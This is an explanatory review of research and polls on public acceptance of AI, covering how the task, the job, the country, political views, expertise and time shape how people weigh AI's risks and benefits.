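| AI less capable, personal treatment unnecessary | Running an experiment with human participants | −0.47 | −0.70 | −0.67 |

Three of the examples come from MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*. Therapy is a likely example of its combination, because MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) lists it among the tasks where people feel a human better recognises their circumstances.

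The figures also show that perceived capability matters much more for some tasks than for others. Without the extreme results, the difference between tasks where AI seems more capable and tasks where it seems less capable is:

impersonal tasks: 0.27 − (−0.47) = 0.74

personal tasks: −0.43 − (−0.36) = −0.07

For sales forecasts and similar tasks, people are much more accepting of AI when it seems better than a human, but they are no more accepting of it where they want personal treatment. The other two checks give nearly the same result, with differences of 0.90 for impersonal tasks and about 0.05 for personal ones. People therefore seem to weigh the same advantage differently depending on the setting, counting it only when the task is impersonal.

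Qin and colleagues did not set out to test how much capability matters in each setting, because their theory predicts only where people will prefer AI. The comparison is also across different studies, and only 14 samples covered tasks where AI seemed more capable but people wanted personal treatment. The skin cancer and sales forecasting tasks differ in more than the need for personal treatment, most obviously in the consequences of a mistake.

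A task can be personal without being emotional. Choosing a film involves little emotion, for example, but people are still reluctant to rely on AI for it because they think their own taste is special. When Qin and colleagues sorted the tasks by how much they involve emotions, rather than by how personal they are, people were roughly neutral between humans and a more capable AI, whether the task was emotional (*d* = 0.18) or not (*d* = 0.07). Neither figure is reliably different from zero.

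Results also vary widely around these averages. Among impersonal tasks at which AI seems more capable, Qin and colleagues expect 80% of new results to fall between −0.14 and +0.67, so some studies will still find a slight preference for humans. And because coders rated the tasks, the meta-analysis doesn't show what each participant thought of them or where participants disagreed about what a task involves. But it also makes a halo effect less of a problem than when the same people rate a task and decide whether to accept AI for it.

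Recruiters and job applicants are likely to disagree about the use of AI in hiring. MIT Sloan points out that a recruiter may see ranking résumés as impersonal work that AI does better than people, while applicants consider their applications very personal. They would then disagree about using the same program even if they agreed on how well it works, because the recruiter uses the ranking and the applicants are the ones being ranked.

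### Robots, domains and the way researchers ask

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effect sizes from two decades of experiments on how consumers respond to AI, covering 76,142 people. The average *d* was −0.21, close to the −0.15 in Li and colleagues' meta-analysis. If ratings on a seven-point scale typically lie 1.5 points from their average, an AI would score about 0.3 points lower than a human (0.21 × 1.5).

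People responded most negatively to AI with a body, such as a robot, and less negatively to AI assistants or plain algorithms. They were also more negative about AI in transport and public safety than in business and management, where it improves productivity. A driverless car can kill its passengers and a police system can get the wrong person jailed, while a poor sales forecast mostly costs money. Differences in perceived risk could explain the pattern without any change in how people weigh benefits and threats, though Zehnle and colleagues' comparison of domains doesn't establish this.

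Qin and colleagues found that AI appreciation was stronger for robots than for algorithms, which seems to contradict the result on AI with a body. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives service robots in restaurants as an example of AI that people appreciate. Perhaps people welcome a robot for an impersonal job that it does well, such as carrying plates, but are more uneasy when it drives or patrols. The two meta-analyses also drew on different experiments, so they may disagree because they covered different mixes of robots.

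How researchers study AI also affects the reactions they find. Zehnle and colleagues found smaller effects in more realistic studies, so people who only imagine using an AI may react more strongly than people who actually use one. Transport and public safety are hard to study realistically because researchers can't easily expose volunteers to a car crash or an arrest, so some of the extra resistance in those domains may come from the method. Positive reactions may also be weaker in more realistic studies, since Qin and colleagues found less appreciation when researchers measured what people did rather than their attitudes.

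Responses to AI have also become less negative over time, especially judgements of its performance and competence. Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion was close to zero in the most recent experiments. If Qin and colleagues' pattern holds, rising ratings of competence should increase acceptance of AI most for impersonal tasks. People might come to believe that an AI therapist knows as much as a human one but still prefer to see the human.

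### The traits a job needs

Researchers can also compare settings by job, because people have fairly clear ideas of what makes a good judge or a good nurse. *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 10,000 people about AI in six jobs: doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist. Each country's sample had 500 people and matched its population in age and gender.

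Participants rated from 0 to 100 how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a good worker in each job should be. After watching a one-minute video about AI, they rated how much of each trait AI could have at its full potential. Finally, they rated how afraid they were of AI in each job.

For each person and job, Dong and colleagues counted how many of the job's eight requirements the person thought AI could meet. Suppose a man thinks that AI could reach 50 for warmth, and that a care worker needs 90 but a journalist only 40. By his ratings, AI meets the warmth requirement for a journalist but not for a care worker. The researchers predicted that the more of a job's requirements people thought AI could meet, the less they would fear AI in that job.

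The prediction held, but only weakly for individuals. Each extra requirement that AI met went with about one point less fear on the 100-point scale, and the number of requirements met explained just 0.4% of the variance in individual answers. When the researchers averaged the answers for each job in each country, it explained 40%. Averages were also much easier to predict than individual answers in the German study of 71 scenarios.

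Part of the 40% comes from differences between jobs that are similar across many countries. For example, people nearly everywhere fear AI judges more than AI journalists. Once the model accounted for each job's general level of fear, the count of requirements explained about 15%. The count therefore helps explain why people fear AI doctors more in one country than in another, but leaves most of the difference unexplained.

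### Fear of AI by job and country

AI judges were the most feared or second most feared in all 20 countries, and AI journalists were the least or second least feared in 17. People across countries tended to want judges to be fair, care workers to be warm, doctors to be sincere and journalists to be determined.

In most countries, people feared AI judges substantially more than the eight traits would predict. Dong and colleagues' data don't show why. Judges can take away a person's freedom and are held accountable for doing so, but accountability isn't one of the eight traits. Administrative law judge was also among the jobs people were least willing to give to AI in Friis and Riley's survey, so some of the fear may reflect a belief that judges should be human, regardless of what traits an AI has.

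Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, at above 64 out of 100, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, at below 53. To check whether these gaps could be due to chance, Dong and colleagues created 20 imaginary countries by drawing answers at random from the whole sample. For each job, average fear typically varied by about 4 to 6 points between the real countries, compared with 1 to 2 points between the imaginary ones.

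Some of the gap between countries may arise because people use rating scales differently. If people in one country avoid high numbers, they will seem less afraid of AI in every job. The ranking of jobs within a country is more reliable evidence, because this habit affects all six ratings.

China, Japan and Turkey were also the only countries where fear did not fall as AI met more requirements. Meeting them may matter less where people are already less afraid of AI, but Dong and colleagues warn that a few exceptions among 20 countries could be due to chance. They found no significant link between fear and national income, religiosity, the rule of law or several measures of culture, though 20 countries are too few to detect a modest link.

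Countries differed even more in how much potential people saw in AI than in how much they feared it. But seeing more potential was not by itself associated with less fear, either among individuals or across countries. To explain fear, the model also had to include what people thought the job required.

These results measure fear of AI, not refusal to accept it. The survey asked about fear but not hope, which may have made people sound more afraid than they are. The job descriptions also did not specify whether AI would replace a doctor or work beside one, and someone who fears an AI doctor may be glad to have a human doctor who uses AI.

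### Different uses within one field

Fields such as government and healthcare include very different uses of AI, so a single rating for a whole field can mislead. In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public about three government uses: deciding on parole, helping people move from welfare into work, and choosing where to settle refugees. A mistake about parole may keep a harmless prisoner in jail or free a dangerous one, which is usually harder to correct than putting someone on the wrong training course in a welfare-to-work programme. In refugee settlement, an AI might match a family with a town where they have a better chance of work.

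The researchers held a Deliberative Poll, where ordinary people learn about and discuss a topic, and compared participants with a control group before and after. Support for using AI in these decisions rose overall once participants knew more about the three uses. This is better evidence than a survey in which knowledgeable people are more favourable, since they may have read about AI because they already liked it.

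Learning about a use may have changed the ratings, for example if participants found the risks smaller than they had imagined. Discussion could also have changed the weights, if participants came to care more about the benefits. We can't tell from an overall rise in acceptance which of these changes caused it, or whether the gap between parole and refugee settlement grew or shrank.

More detail can also lower support. *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Social Services* reports an Australian survey in which every specific use had less support than AI in general. The most popular health use, with 42.3% support, was an AI that recommends diagnoses and treatments but gives patients different care depending on whether they share their health records. The most popular welfare use, with 38.9% support, was an AI that finds more overpayments by checking people in "high-risk"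 groups twice as often, even if they have done nothing wrong. These descriptions included drawbacks that a question about AI in general leaves out. In the study by Araujo and colleagues, by contrast, people judged AI more favourably when asked about specific decisions.

How directly a decision affects people also matters. König and Arnesen (2025), in *How government uses of artificial intelligence*, presented two uses in education to 4,569 people in Norway. In one, a teacher used AI to help assess students, and in the other, a public servant used it to divide funds among schools. Participants saw both officials as less warm and less competent when they used AI, and they found decisions less acceptable when they saw the official this way. The effect of AI was stronger for the teacher, who deals with students in person. Both uses are in the same school system and leave a human in charge, so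 neither the field nor full automation explains the difference. The decisions still differ in other ways, since a grade affects one student more than a budget affects each of many students.

Medicine shows most clearly why the field in which AI is used is too broad a category. Healthcare was the most trusted use of AI in most of the countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed. Yet *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* reports that studies comparing several fields have consistently found acceptance in medicine to be among the lowest. Someone who pictures software helping a radiologist will answer differently from someone who pictures an AI deciding on surgery.

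Organising a hospital can involve decisions as serious as diagnosis. An appointment system affects mainly convenience, but the order in which an emergency department treats patients can determine who survives. In the data for *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?*, Americans gave almost identical ratings to AI that sorts emergency patients by urgency (3.75 out of 7) and AI that decides on a person's treatment (3.73). More people called the treatment decision risky (77%, compared with 68% for the sorting), but almost twice as many said that the sorting reduces accountability (46%, compared with 24% for the treatment decision).

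The illness may matter less than what the AI does about it. In *LLMs for health*, Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026) asked 1,388 Dutch adults to imagine seeing a doctor or psychologist, then using a chatbot to answer their questions or summarise a letter about a condition such as anaemia or an eating disorder. Whether the condition was physical or psychological made no clear difference to perceived benefits, perceived risks or the intention to use the chatbot. People were very slightly less willing to use it for more sensitive conditions (2.75 out of 5) than for less sensitive ones (2.83).

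Perceived benefits predicted the intention to use the chatbot more strongly than perceived risks did, with standardised coefficients of 0.51 and −0.16. Beets and colleagues suggest that the topic might affect how much weight people give to benefits and risks, but they do not report testing whether these weights changed with the condition. In every scenario, a professional had already seen the patient and the AI only gave explanations. The difference between anaemia and an eating disorder might have been much larger if the AI had made the diagnosis.

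### From general views of AI to military AI

Few people have experience of military AI, so they may judge it by what they think of AI in general. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested this in January 2026 with 9,000 people in the United States, Britain, China, Taiwan and five EU countries. Participants rated how appropriate six military uses were. The uses varied in whether they involved lethal force and in how much they left to the AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

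Support was higher for non-lethal uses and fell as the AI did more by itself. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. But the researchers used only one example for each combination of lethality and automation, so other differences between the examples may have influenced the answers. For instance, disrupting enemy communications and recommending an evacuation route differ in purpose as well as in automation.

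People's general views of AI did carry over to its military uses. Those who thought AI good for society, for example because it helps the economy or helps governments manage crises, were more supportive of its military use. This belief was the strongest predictor of support, ahead of a general readiness to use military force. People who supported one military use also tended to support the others. Similarly, people's moral attitudes to different civilian uses shared a single underlying factor.

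Participants who morally objected to machines making life-and-death decisions were less supportive of fully autonomous lethal force, but not clearly less supportive of military AI overall. Someone can firmly believe that a machine should never decide to kill and still accept one that analyzes satellite images, because that use doesn't violate the belief.

People who thought AI more dangerous to society were more supportive of military AI, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people see military AI as a strategic necessity. A voter who fears AI because she thinks it immensely powerful may want her own army to have it before an enemy does. Some participants may also tend to choose high numbers on any scale, which would raise both ratings. The questions about risk covered harms such as job losses and the manipulation of voters rather than the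 dangers of any one weapon, so the result doesn't mean that people prefer riskier weapons.

National circumstances also influenced the answers. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI, while in Britain and the United States, people who trusted the United States were more supportive. Opinions about a foreign power seem to matter most where that power is important to the country's security.

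### Whether the weights really change

The strongest evidence that the setting changes how people rate risk and benefit, but not how much weight they give each, comes from Brauner and colleagues. One set of weights explained 96.5% of the differences between 71 scenarios, from medicine to warfare, so separate weights for each setting could explain little more. Eriksson and colleagues, however, found that benefit counted for more in personal uses (a coefficient of +2.72) than in organisational ones (+1.05), while dishonesty counted for less (−1.16 compared with −2.27). These differences are imprecise because the study included only 40 uses of each kind.

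In *Population preferences for AI system features across eight different decision-making contexts*, Holm and Ploug (2023) surveyed 643 Danish adults in December 2021. Respondents said how far they agreed that each of five safeguards was important to them when AI helps to make a decision about them. The table shows average answers for four of the eight settings on a scale from 1 ("completely agree") to 5 ("completely disagree"), so lower numbers mean greater importance.

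| It is important that … | Medical diagnosis | Ambulance dispatch | Consumer loan | Parking ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a human is responsible for the decision | 1.36 | 1.59 | 1.76 | 1.90 |
| a human can explain the system's decision | 1.49 | 1.73 | 1.69 | 1.78 |
| I know that AI is involved | 1.61 | 1.88 | 1.85 | 1.87 |
| I know that the AI does not discriminate | 1.53 | 1.54 | 1.62 | 1.68 |
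| the AI performs at least as well as a human | 1.57 | 1.63 | 1.73 | 1.80 |

Participants considered human responsibility clearly more important for a diagnosis than for a parking ticket, but protection against discrimination almost equally important in every setting. Holm and Ploug describe the differences between settings as generally small. The survey may understate them, though, because more than half of participants chose "completely agree" for most of the safeguards and so could not show that a safeguard mattered even more in one setting than in another. Participants also did not have to give anything up in return for a safeguard.

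None of the eight settings was trivial, either. Nussberger and colleagues did include a trivial use, an AI that organises pictures, and people thought explanations were much less important for it than for an AI that reviews parole. The importance of a safeguard therefore depends on the setting, but the difference may be hard to see when all the decisions matter to people.

The evidence for fixed weights conflicts less with the evidence for changing weights than it seems to, because the studies measure different things. Brauner and colleagues asked people how risky and useful each scenario was overall. To answer, people have to decide what matters in that setting. Someone who thinks care workers need warmth will probably count an AI's coldness as a risk in a nursing home but not in a newspaper office. Her rating of the overall risk then already reflects the importance of warmth, so the same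 weights can fit both jobs.

In Dong and colleagues' study, participants rated AI's potential for warmth only once, so the difference between jobs came entirely from how much warmth they thought each job needed. Qin and colleagues' meta-analysis likewise found that an advantage in capability mattered a lot in impersonal tasks and not at all in personal ones. The military survey found a similar pattern in objections to machines that kill.

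When researchers ask about risk and benefit as a whole, the setting mostly changes how high people rate each one. When they ask about particular qualities, such as warmth, capability or human responsibility, the setting mostly changes how much each quality affects acceptance. The second finding is less certain, because most of the evidence comes from comparing different tasks rather than from experiments that change only the setting, but it is more useful for predicting how people will react to an improvement. People should be more willing to accept AI for sales forecasts if it becomes more accurate, but greater accuracy may make little difference in therapy unless clients also feel that the AI understands them.

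## Differences between people, experts and countries

People may disagree about an AI judge because they see different risks and benefits, or because they weigh them differently. The same may be true when people's views of AI differ between settings. Better information could settle a disagreement about how many mistakes the AI would make, but not one about how much a mistake matters.

### Four values and the benefits people see

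*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) reports a May 2021 survey of 3,524 US adults. Participants answered questions about AI in general and then about three of six uses: predictive policing, the automation of work, medical diagnosis, self-driving cars, personalised news and recommendations, and autonomous weapons. Before the questions on each use, they read two sentences about its possible benefits and dangers.

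The survey also measured four values. Individualists think people should look after themselves without help or interference from society. Egalitarians want more equality between groups that differ in race, gender, wealth or power. Risk-averse people avoid risks in general, and techno-sceptics feel uneasy about new technology and doubt the motives of the companies behind it.

As with other technologies, techno-sceptics were less supportive of using AI and individualists were more supportive. Egalitarians and risk-averse people also tended to be more supportive, although both are usually wary of new technology. O’Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may expect automated systems to weaken hierarchies they think harmful. That would fit the finding that people who fear discrimination often prefer to have an algorithm judge them. It doesn't explain why egalitarians were also more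 supportive of AI weapons. That support may have more to do with the description they read, which mentioned putting fewer service members in danger.

Values seem to affect what people expect from AI as well as what they want from it. The researchers' model explained 27% of the variation in how much people expected to benefit personally when it included the four values, and 13% when it didn't. About half of the combined effect of values and demographic traits on support for AI came through perceived benefit. The other half might come from perceived risk, which the survey didn't measure for AI, or from people weighing the same benefits differently. The model assumes that seeing benefits makes people support AI, but the effect may run in the other direction.

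Perceived benefit strongly predicted support for using AI, but only weakly predicted whether people wanted it "carefully managed" or regulated by the government. Older and more conservative people saw less benefit in AI and were less keen to use it, but they were also less keen on government regulation. People with higher incomes, city dwellers and those in analytical jobs expected to benefit more from AI and were more likely to want regulation. Views on regulation seem to depend more on what people think of government than on what they think of AI, so people who want strict rules may also be keen to use AI.

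### How experts differ from the public

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues put the same questions to 425 students finishing an AI course in an online master's programme, most of whom already worked in technology. On a five-point scale, they scored 1.17 points higher than the public on support for using AI and 1.04 points higher on expected personal benefit. On government regulation, the two groups differed by only 0.02.

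Only about 12% of the students worked directly in AI, so they were technically trained people rather than leading specialists. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues found a similar gap in US surveys from 2024, in which 76% of AI experts but 24% of the public expected AI to benefit them personally. Similarly, 73% of experts and 23% of the public were positive about how AI will affect the way people do their jobs over the next 20 years. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* also lists areas where the two groups agreed, including government regulation, corporate responsibility, and concerns about bias and misinformation.

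Brauner and colleagues asked 119 academic AI experts, mostly in Germany, to rate the same 71 scenarios as the 1,100 members of the German public. The table shows average ratings for four scenarios on the scale from −1 to +1.

| In ten years, AI … | Risk: experts | Risk: public | Benefit: experts | Benefit: public | Overall: experts | Overall: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| drives cars independently | −0.11 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
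| decides on medical treatments | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.39 | −0.15 |
| administers justice | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.22 | −0.26 | −0.12 | −0.43 |
| divides society | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.53 | −0.23 | −0.78 | −0.40 |

Experts were more positive than the public on average, but they rated plainly bad outcomes, such as AI dividing society, more harshly. Their ratings also varied more across scenarios than the public's did. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found the same difference between their two groups. The figures for single scenarios are rough because only about 25 experts rated each one.

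### Why experts and the public disagree

The finding that the public gives risk about half as much weight as benefit, and experts about a third, comes from formulas that predict each person's average verdict from that person's average ratings of risk and benefit:

public: overall evaluation = −0.036 − (0.361 × risk) + (0.703 × benefit)

experts: overall evaluation = −0.101 − (0.195 × risk) + (0.623 × benefit)

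The public gives risk 0.51 times as much weight as benefit, while experts give it 0.31 times as much. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the journal version, *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026), keeps the finding that experts give benefits about three times as much weight as risks.

However, when the 71-scenario formula includes only risk and benefit, the public's weight for risk is about 70% of its weight for benefit (0.504 ÷ 0.710 ≈ 0.71). Both results use the same German answers, but the weights need not match because the formulas explain different things. The scenario formula shows why some scenarios get better verdicts than others, while the formulas above, which average each person's answers to 15 scenarios, show why some people are more positive about AI than others.

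Whether the analysis compares people or scenarios matters even more for experts. When Brauner and colleagues compared scenarios, the coefficient for risk was practically the same for experts (−0.483) and the public (−0.504). Experts therefore mark down a risky scenario about as much as the public does, and it is too simple to say that they care less about risk. They differ from the public in that experts who see a lot of risk in AI generally are not much more negative about it than experts who see little.

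We can also use the formulas to check how much of the disagreement comes from the weights. The public's average ratings were 0.347 for risk and −0.052 for benefit, and the experts' were 0.193 and 0.153. The table shows the result of applying each formula to each set of ratings.

| | Public's formula | Experts' formula |
|---|---|---|
| Public's ratings | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Experts' ratings | 0.00 | −0.04 |

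The public and experts differ in their average verdicts on AI almost entirely because they see different levels of risk and benefit, rather than because they weigh them differently. If the public saw the risks and benefits that experts see but kept its own weights, its average verdict would rise from −0.20 to about zero, slightly above the experts' average. If it kept its own ratings but used the experts' weights and starting value, its average verdict would not change, because the experts' lower starting value offsets the lower weight they give to risk.

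The difference between experts and the public doesn't mean that the public is wrong or would change its mind if it knew what experts know. A halo effect may have influenced both groups. An expert who has spent years on AI, for example, may rate it as safe because they like it. The groups may also have given different ratings because the question was about risk "for you personally", and a professor may have less to fear from automated hiring than a warehouse worker.

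Experts also differ from the public in ways other than knowledge. About four fifths of the experts in both studies were men. In the American study, the students were younger, richer, more egalitarian, less individualistic and less sceptical about technology than the public. Most of these traits are associated with support for AI, regardless of how much a person knows about it.

Professional self-interest could be another reason for experts' optimism, but the evidence is mixed. Compared with the public, the American students saw much more benefit to society in self-driving cars (1.29 points) and automated work (0.76 points), both of which offer large commercial opportunities. Yet they saw slightly less benefit than the public did in recommendation systems, which also earn the industry a lot of money.

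### Political differences

*Artificial intelligence* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the annual British Social Attitudes report, analyses political differences in the UK survey of late 2024. Respondents rated how beneficial and how concerning they found eight uses of AI. Subtracting concern from benefit gives a score from −3 to +3, which is positive when benefits outweigh concerns.

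The researchers compared the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third. They also compared the most libertarian third, who put individual freedom first, with the most authoritarian third, who put social order first. The table shows six of the eight uses.

| Use of AI | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting cancer risk | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
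| Facial recognition in policing | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Judging loan repayment risk | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Robotic care assistants | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Deciding welfare eligibility | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

Politics made a large difference to people's views on using AI in policing and welfare, which were political issues long before AI, but almost no difference to their views on using it to detect cancer. Authoritarians liked driverless cars and care robots less than libertarians did, so they are not keener on AI in general. They seem to favour it where it helps the state keep order.

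People on the left and right saw similar benefits but had different levels of concern. For mental health chatbots, 36% of the left and 35% of the right saw a benefit, but 68% of the left and 59% of the right were concerned. More people on the left worried about false accusations from facial recognition (63%, against 45% on the right), discrimination in welfare decisions (23% against 8%) and care workers losing their jobs to robots (62% against 44%).

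These answers don't show whether people on the left and right disagree about how likely each harm is or about how much it matters. A left-wing respondent who picks discrimination from a list of concerns may think it more likely than a right-wing respondent does, or may think it equally likely but care more about it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask respondents both how likely each harm is and how bad it would be.

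Political views also leave most of the disagreement unexplained. Together with ethnicity, income, age, education and digital skills, they accounted for 16% of the differences in scores for facial recognition, 9% for welfare and no more than 5% for any other use. Personal exposure to a harm can matter as much as ideology. Facial recognition has a record of bias against ethnic minorities, and 57% of Black respondents were concerned about its use in policing, compared with 39% of the public. But Black respondents were more positive than others about large language models, so they were not more suspicious of AI in general.

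People disagreed much less about regulation than about AI itself. Laws and regulations would make 76% of people on the left and 70% on the right more comfortable with AI, as well as 77% of libertarians and 67% of authoritarians.

In the United States, Democrats are now more worried about AI than Republicans. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In the 2021 survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, conservatives were more hesitant about AI, although they were more supportive of its use in policing and weapons. The two surveys asked different questions, so they don't prove that the parties have switched positions on AI, but they suggest that the link between ideology and attitudes to AI isn't fixed.

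In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican trusted the US government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic, IT-Online reports. Republicans usually trust the government less than Democrats do on regulation, but a Republican president had taken office that January, which may partly explain the result.

### What knowledge of AI does

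Companies and governments often assume that people would accept AI if they understood it better. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) reviews several studies that seem to support this assumption. In German research by Said and colleagues, people who knew more about AI saw more benefit and less risk in it. Horowitz and colleagues found that people with more knowledge and experience were more willing to use or support self-driving cars and autonomous surgery, but not autonomous weapons.

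Other studies suggest the opposite. Brauner and colleagues cite work by Sangwon Lee and colleagues in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it. In 2025, the marketing researchers Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported that people with lower AI literacy are typically more receptive to AI. They attributed this to a sense of magic, because AI that writes a poem inspires more awe in someone who doesn't know how it works. The less knowledgeable people did not think AI was more capable or more ethical, so they viewed it more favourably without expecting better results.

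The findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because "knowledge" can mean several things. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may feel familiar with AI but do badly on a test of how it works. Familiarity could make people more comfortable with AI, while technical understanding could make them less awed by it. People can also learn about benefits and risks at the same time, and become both keener to use AI and more worried about its effects on society.

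In most of these studies, enthusiasm for AI may also have led people to learn about it. The Deliberative Poll on parole, welfare and refugee settlement avoided this problem and found that information can raise support, but its participants heard about particular uses in an organised discussion. Other kinds of information, such as a course on how facial recognition fails, might lower support.

### Comparing countries

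In 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries and ran separate surveys in the United States. Across all 25 countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. Concern was highest in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, where about half of adults were more concerned than excited. People who were more excited than concerned were not the largest group in any country.

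Income is the most common explanation for differences between countries. In the 47-country survey by Gillespie and colleagues, people in emerging economies expected more benefit from AI and accepted it more. A 2021 survey of eight countries by Kelley and colleagues, cited by Brauner and colleagues, likewise found more worry in developed countries and more excitement in developing ones, so the pattern predates ChatGPT. But Brazil is among the five most concerned countries in Pew's survey, and it is the only one of the five that isn't rich. And if wealth itself made people wary, richer people would be warier than poorer people in the same country, but in Britain and the United States they are more positive.

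Pew found that people in richer countries have usually heard more about AI. The share who had heard or read a lot about it ranged from 12% in Kenya to 53% in Japan. Within countries, the groups that know most about AI, such as the young, the educated and frequent internet users, are also the most enthusiastic. Yet most of the countries with the greatest concern are rich ones where AI is widely known, so the pattern within countries need not hold between them. People in rich countries may have more to lose from AI, such as a secure office job, whether or not they have heard much about it.

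Trust in institutions could explain attitudes to AI in some countries. Only 22% of Greeks trust their country to regulate AI effectively, the lowest share in the survey, and Greece is among the most concerned countries. In India, 89% trust their country to do so, and Indians accept AI more than people in most other countries in the survey by Gillespie and colleagues. But Indians also reported some of the greatest fear of AI in six occupations, so trust may make people more willing to accept AI without making them less afraid of it. Trust in a country's ability to regulate AI may also reflect people's general opinion of their government, as the American party figures suggest.

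Culture is the hardest explanation to test. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues showed that values predict attitudes among Americans, but not whether countries such as India and Greece differ because their people have different values. Dong and colleagues found no significant link between national culture and fear of AI, though they had data on only 20 countries. Researchers who attribute a difference to culture often haven't measured culture and are only using the word for whatever income and trust don't explain.

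Income, trust and exposure to AI also tend to vary together, which makes them hard to separate with only 25 countries. A better test would measure all three for each person in many countries, and check whether people who are similar on all three still differ between countries.

### People whom online surveys miss

Some differences between countries come from who answers the questions. An online survey can't reach people who are offline, and frequent internet users tend to be more enthusiastic about AI. Suppose that in two countries 70% of people who are online accept AI, and 45% of those who are offline do. In one country 95% of adults are online, and in the other only 40% are:

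mostly online: (0.95 × 70) + (0.05 × 45) ≈ 69%

mostly offline: (0.40 × 70) + (0.60 × 45) = 55%

If an online survey reported 70% support for AI in two countries, one mostly online and the other not, the figure could be almost right for the first but 15 points too high for the second. Since poorer countries usually have more people offline, online surveys probably exaggerate how much more they favour AI than richer countries do. Adjusting for age and education, as Gillespie and colleagues did, only partly corrects this, because a young graduate without internet access may still think differently from one who is always online.

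Pew used nationally representative samples, which makes its survey a better guide to countries such as Kenya. The British survey recruited extra people from digitally excluded groups. Sippy and colleagues found that people with basic digital skills scored robotic care assistants 0.45 points higher than people without them, after adjusting for age, income, education, ethnicity and political views. That difference is larger than the gap between left and right on the same use, so leaving out people without digital skills can distort a survey's results even in a rich country.

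## Why use rises while approval falls

Americans use AI more than they did a few years ago, but they feel worse about it. In June 2026, 52% of US adults said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned, as Park reports in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). That ratio of nearly six to one is up from about two to one in 2021, when the Pew Research Center first asked the question. Meanwhile, the share who use chatbots rose from 33% in the summer of 2024 to about half in early 2026, and a quarter now use them daily, according to Novak's *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society* (2026).

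### When opinion worsened

The table shows Pew's results for each year. The 2026 chatbot figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults, as reported in Southern's *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (2026).

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
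| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |
| Use chatbots | – | – | – | 33% | – | 49% |

Over five years, AI use rose and approval fell, but almost all of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT became famous. Since 2024, chatbot use has grown by half, while opinion has stayed poor and concern has barely changed. These dates would not fit the explanation that people become more hostile to AI when they start using it.

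Park reports that concern has kept rising among young adults and that more people now fear job losses. YouGov also found concerns rising quickly in September 2026.

Estimates of use vary too. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, an Elon University poll, 65% of adults said in May 2026 that they had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025 (Rainie and Anderson, 2026). Weekly users can't outnumber all users, so unless use jumped between February and May, the gap between 65% and Pew's 49% must come mostly from differences in the questions or samples. Both surveys show a large increase in use.

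### How the question changes the answer

Two other polls from late 2026 asked people for their overall view of AI in different words. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a telephone survey. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports a poll that the polling company Ipsos ran for ABC News and The Washington Post.

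| Source | Question about AI | Negative | Positive | Middle answer or no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | More concerned or more excited? | 52% | 9% | 37% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | More harm or more good in day-to-day life? | 53% | 34% | 13% |
| ABC News | Good or bad for society? | 57% | 42% | – |
| ABC News | Good or bad for you personally? | 49% | 50% | – |

In the first three rows, the negative share stays between 52% and 57%, while the positive share ranges from 9% to 42%. The positive share is lowest where people could say they felt both ways equally. "Most Americans are negative about AI" is therefore a safer summary than "six times as many are negative as positive".

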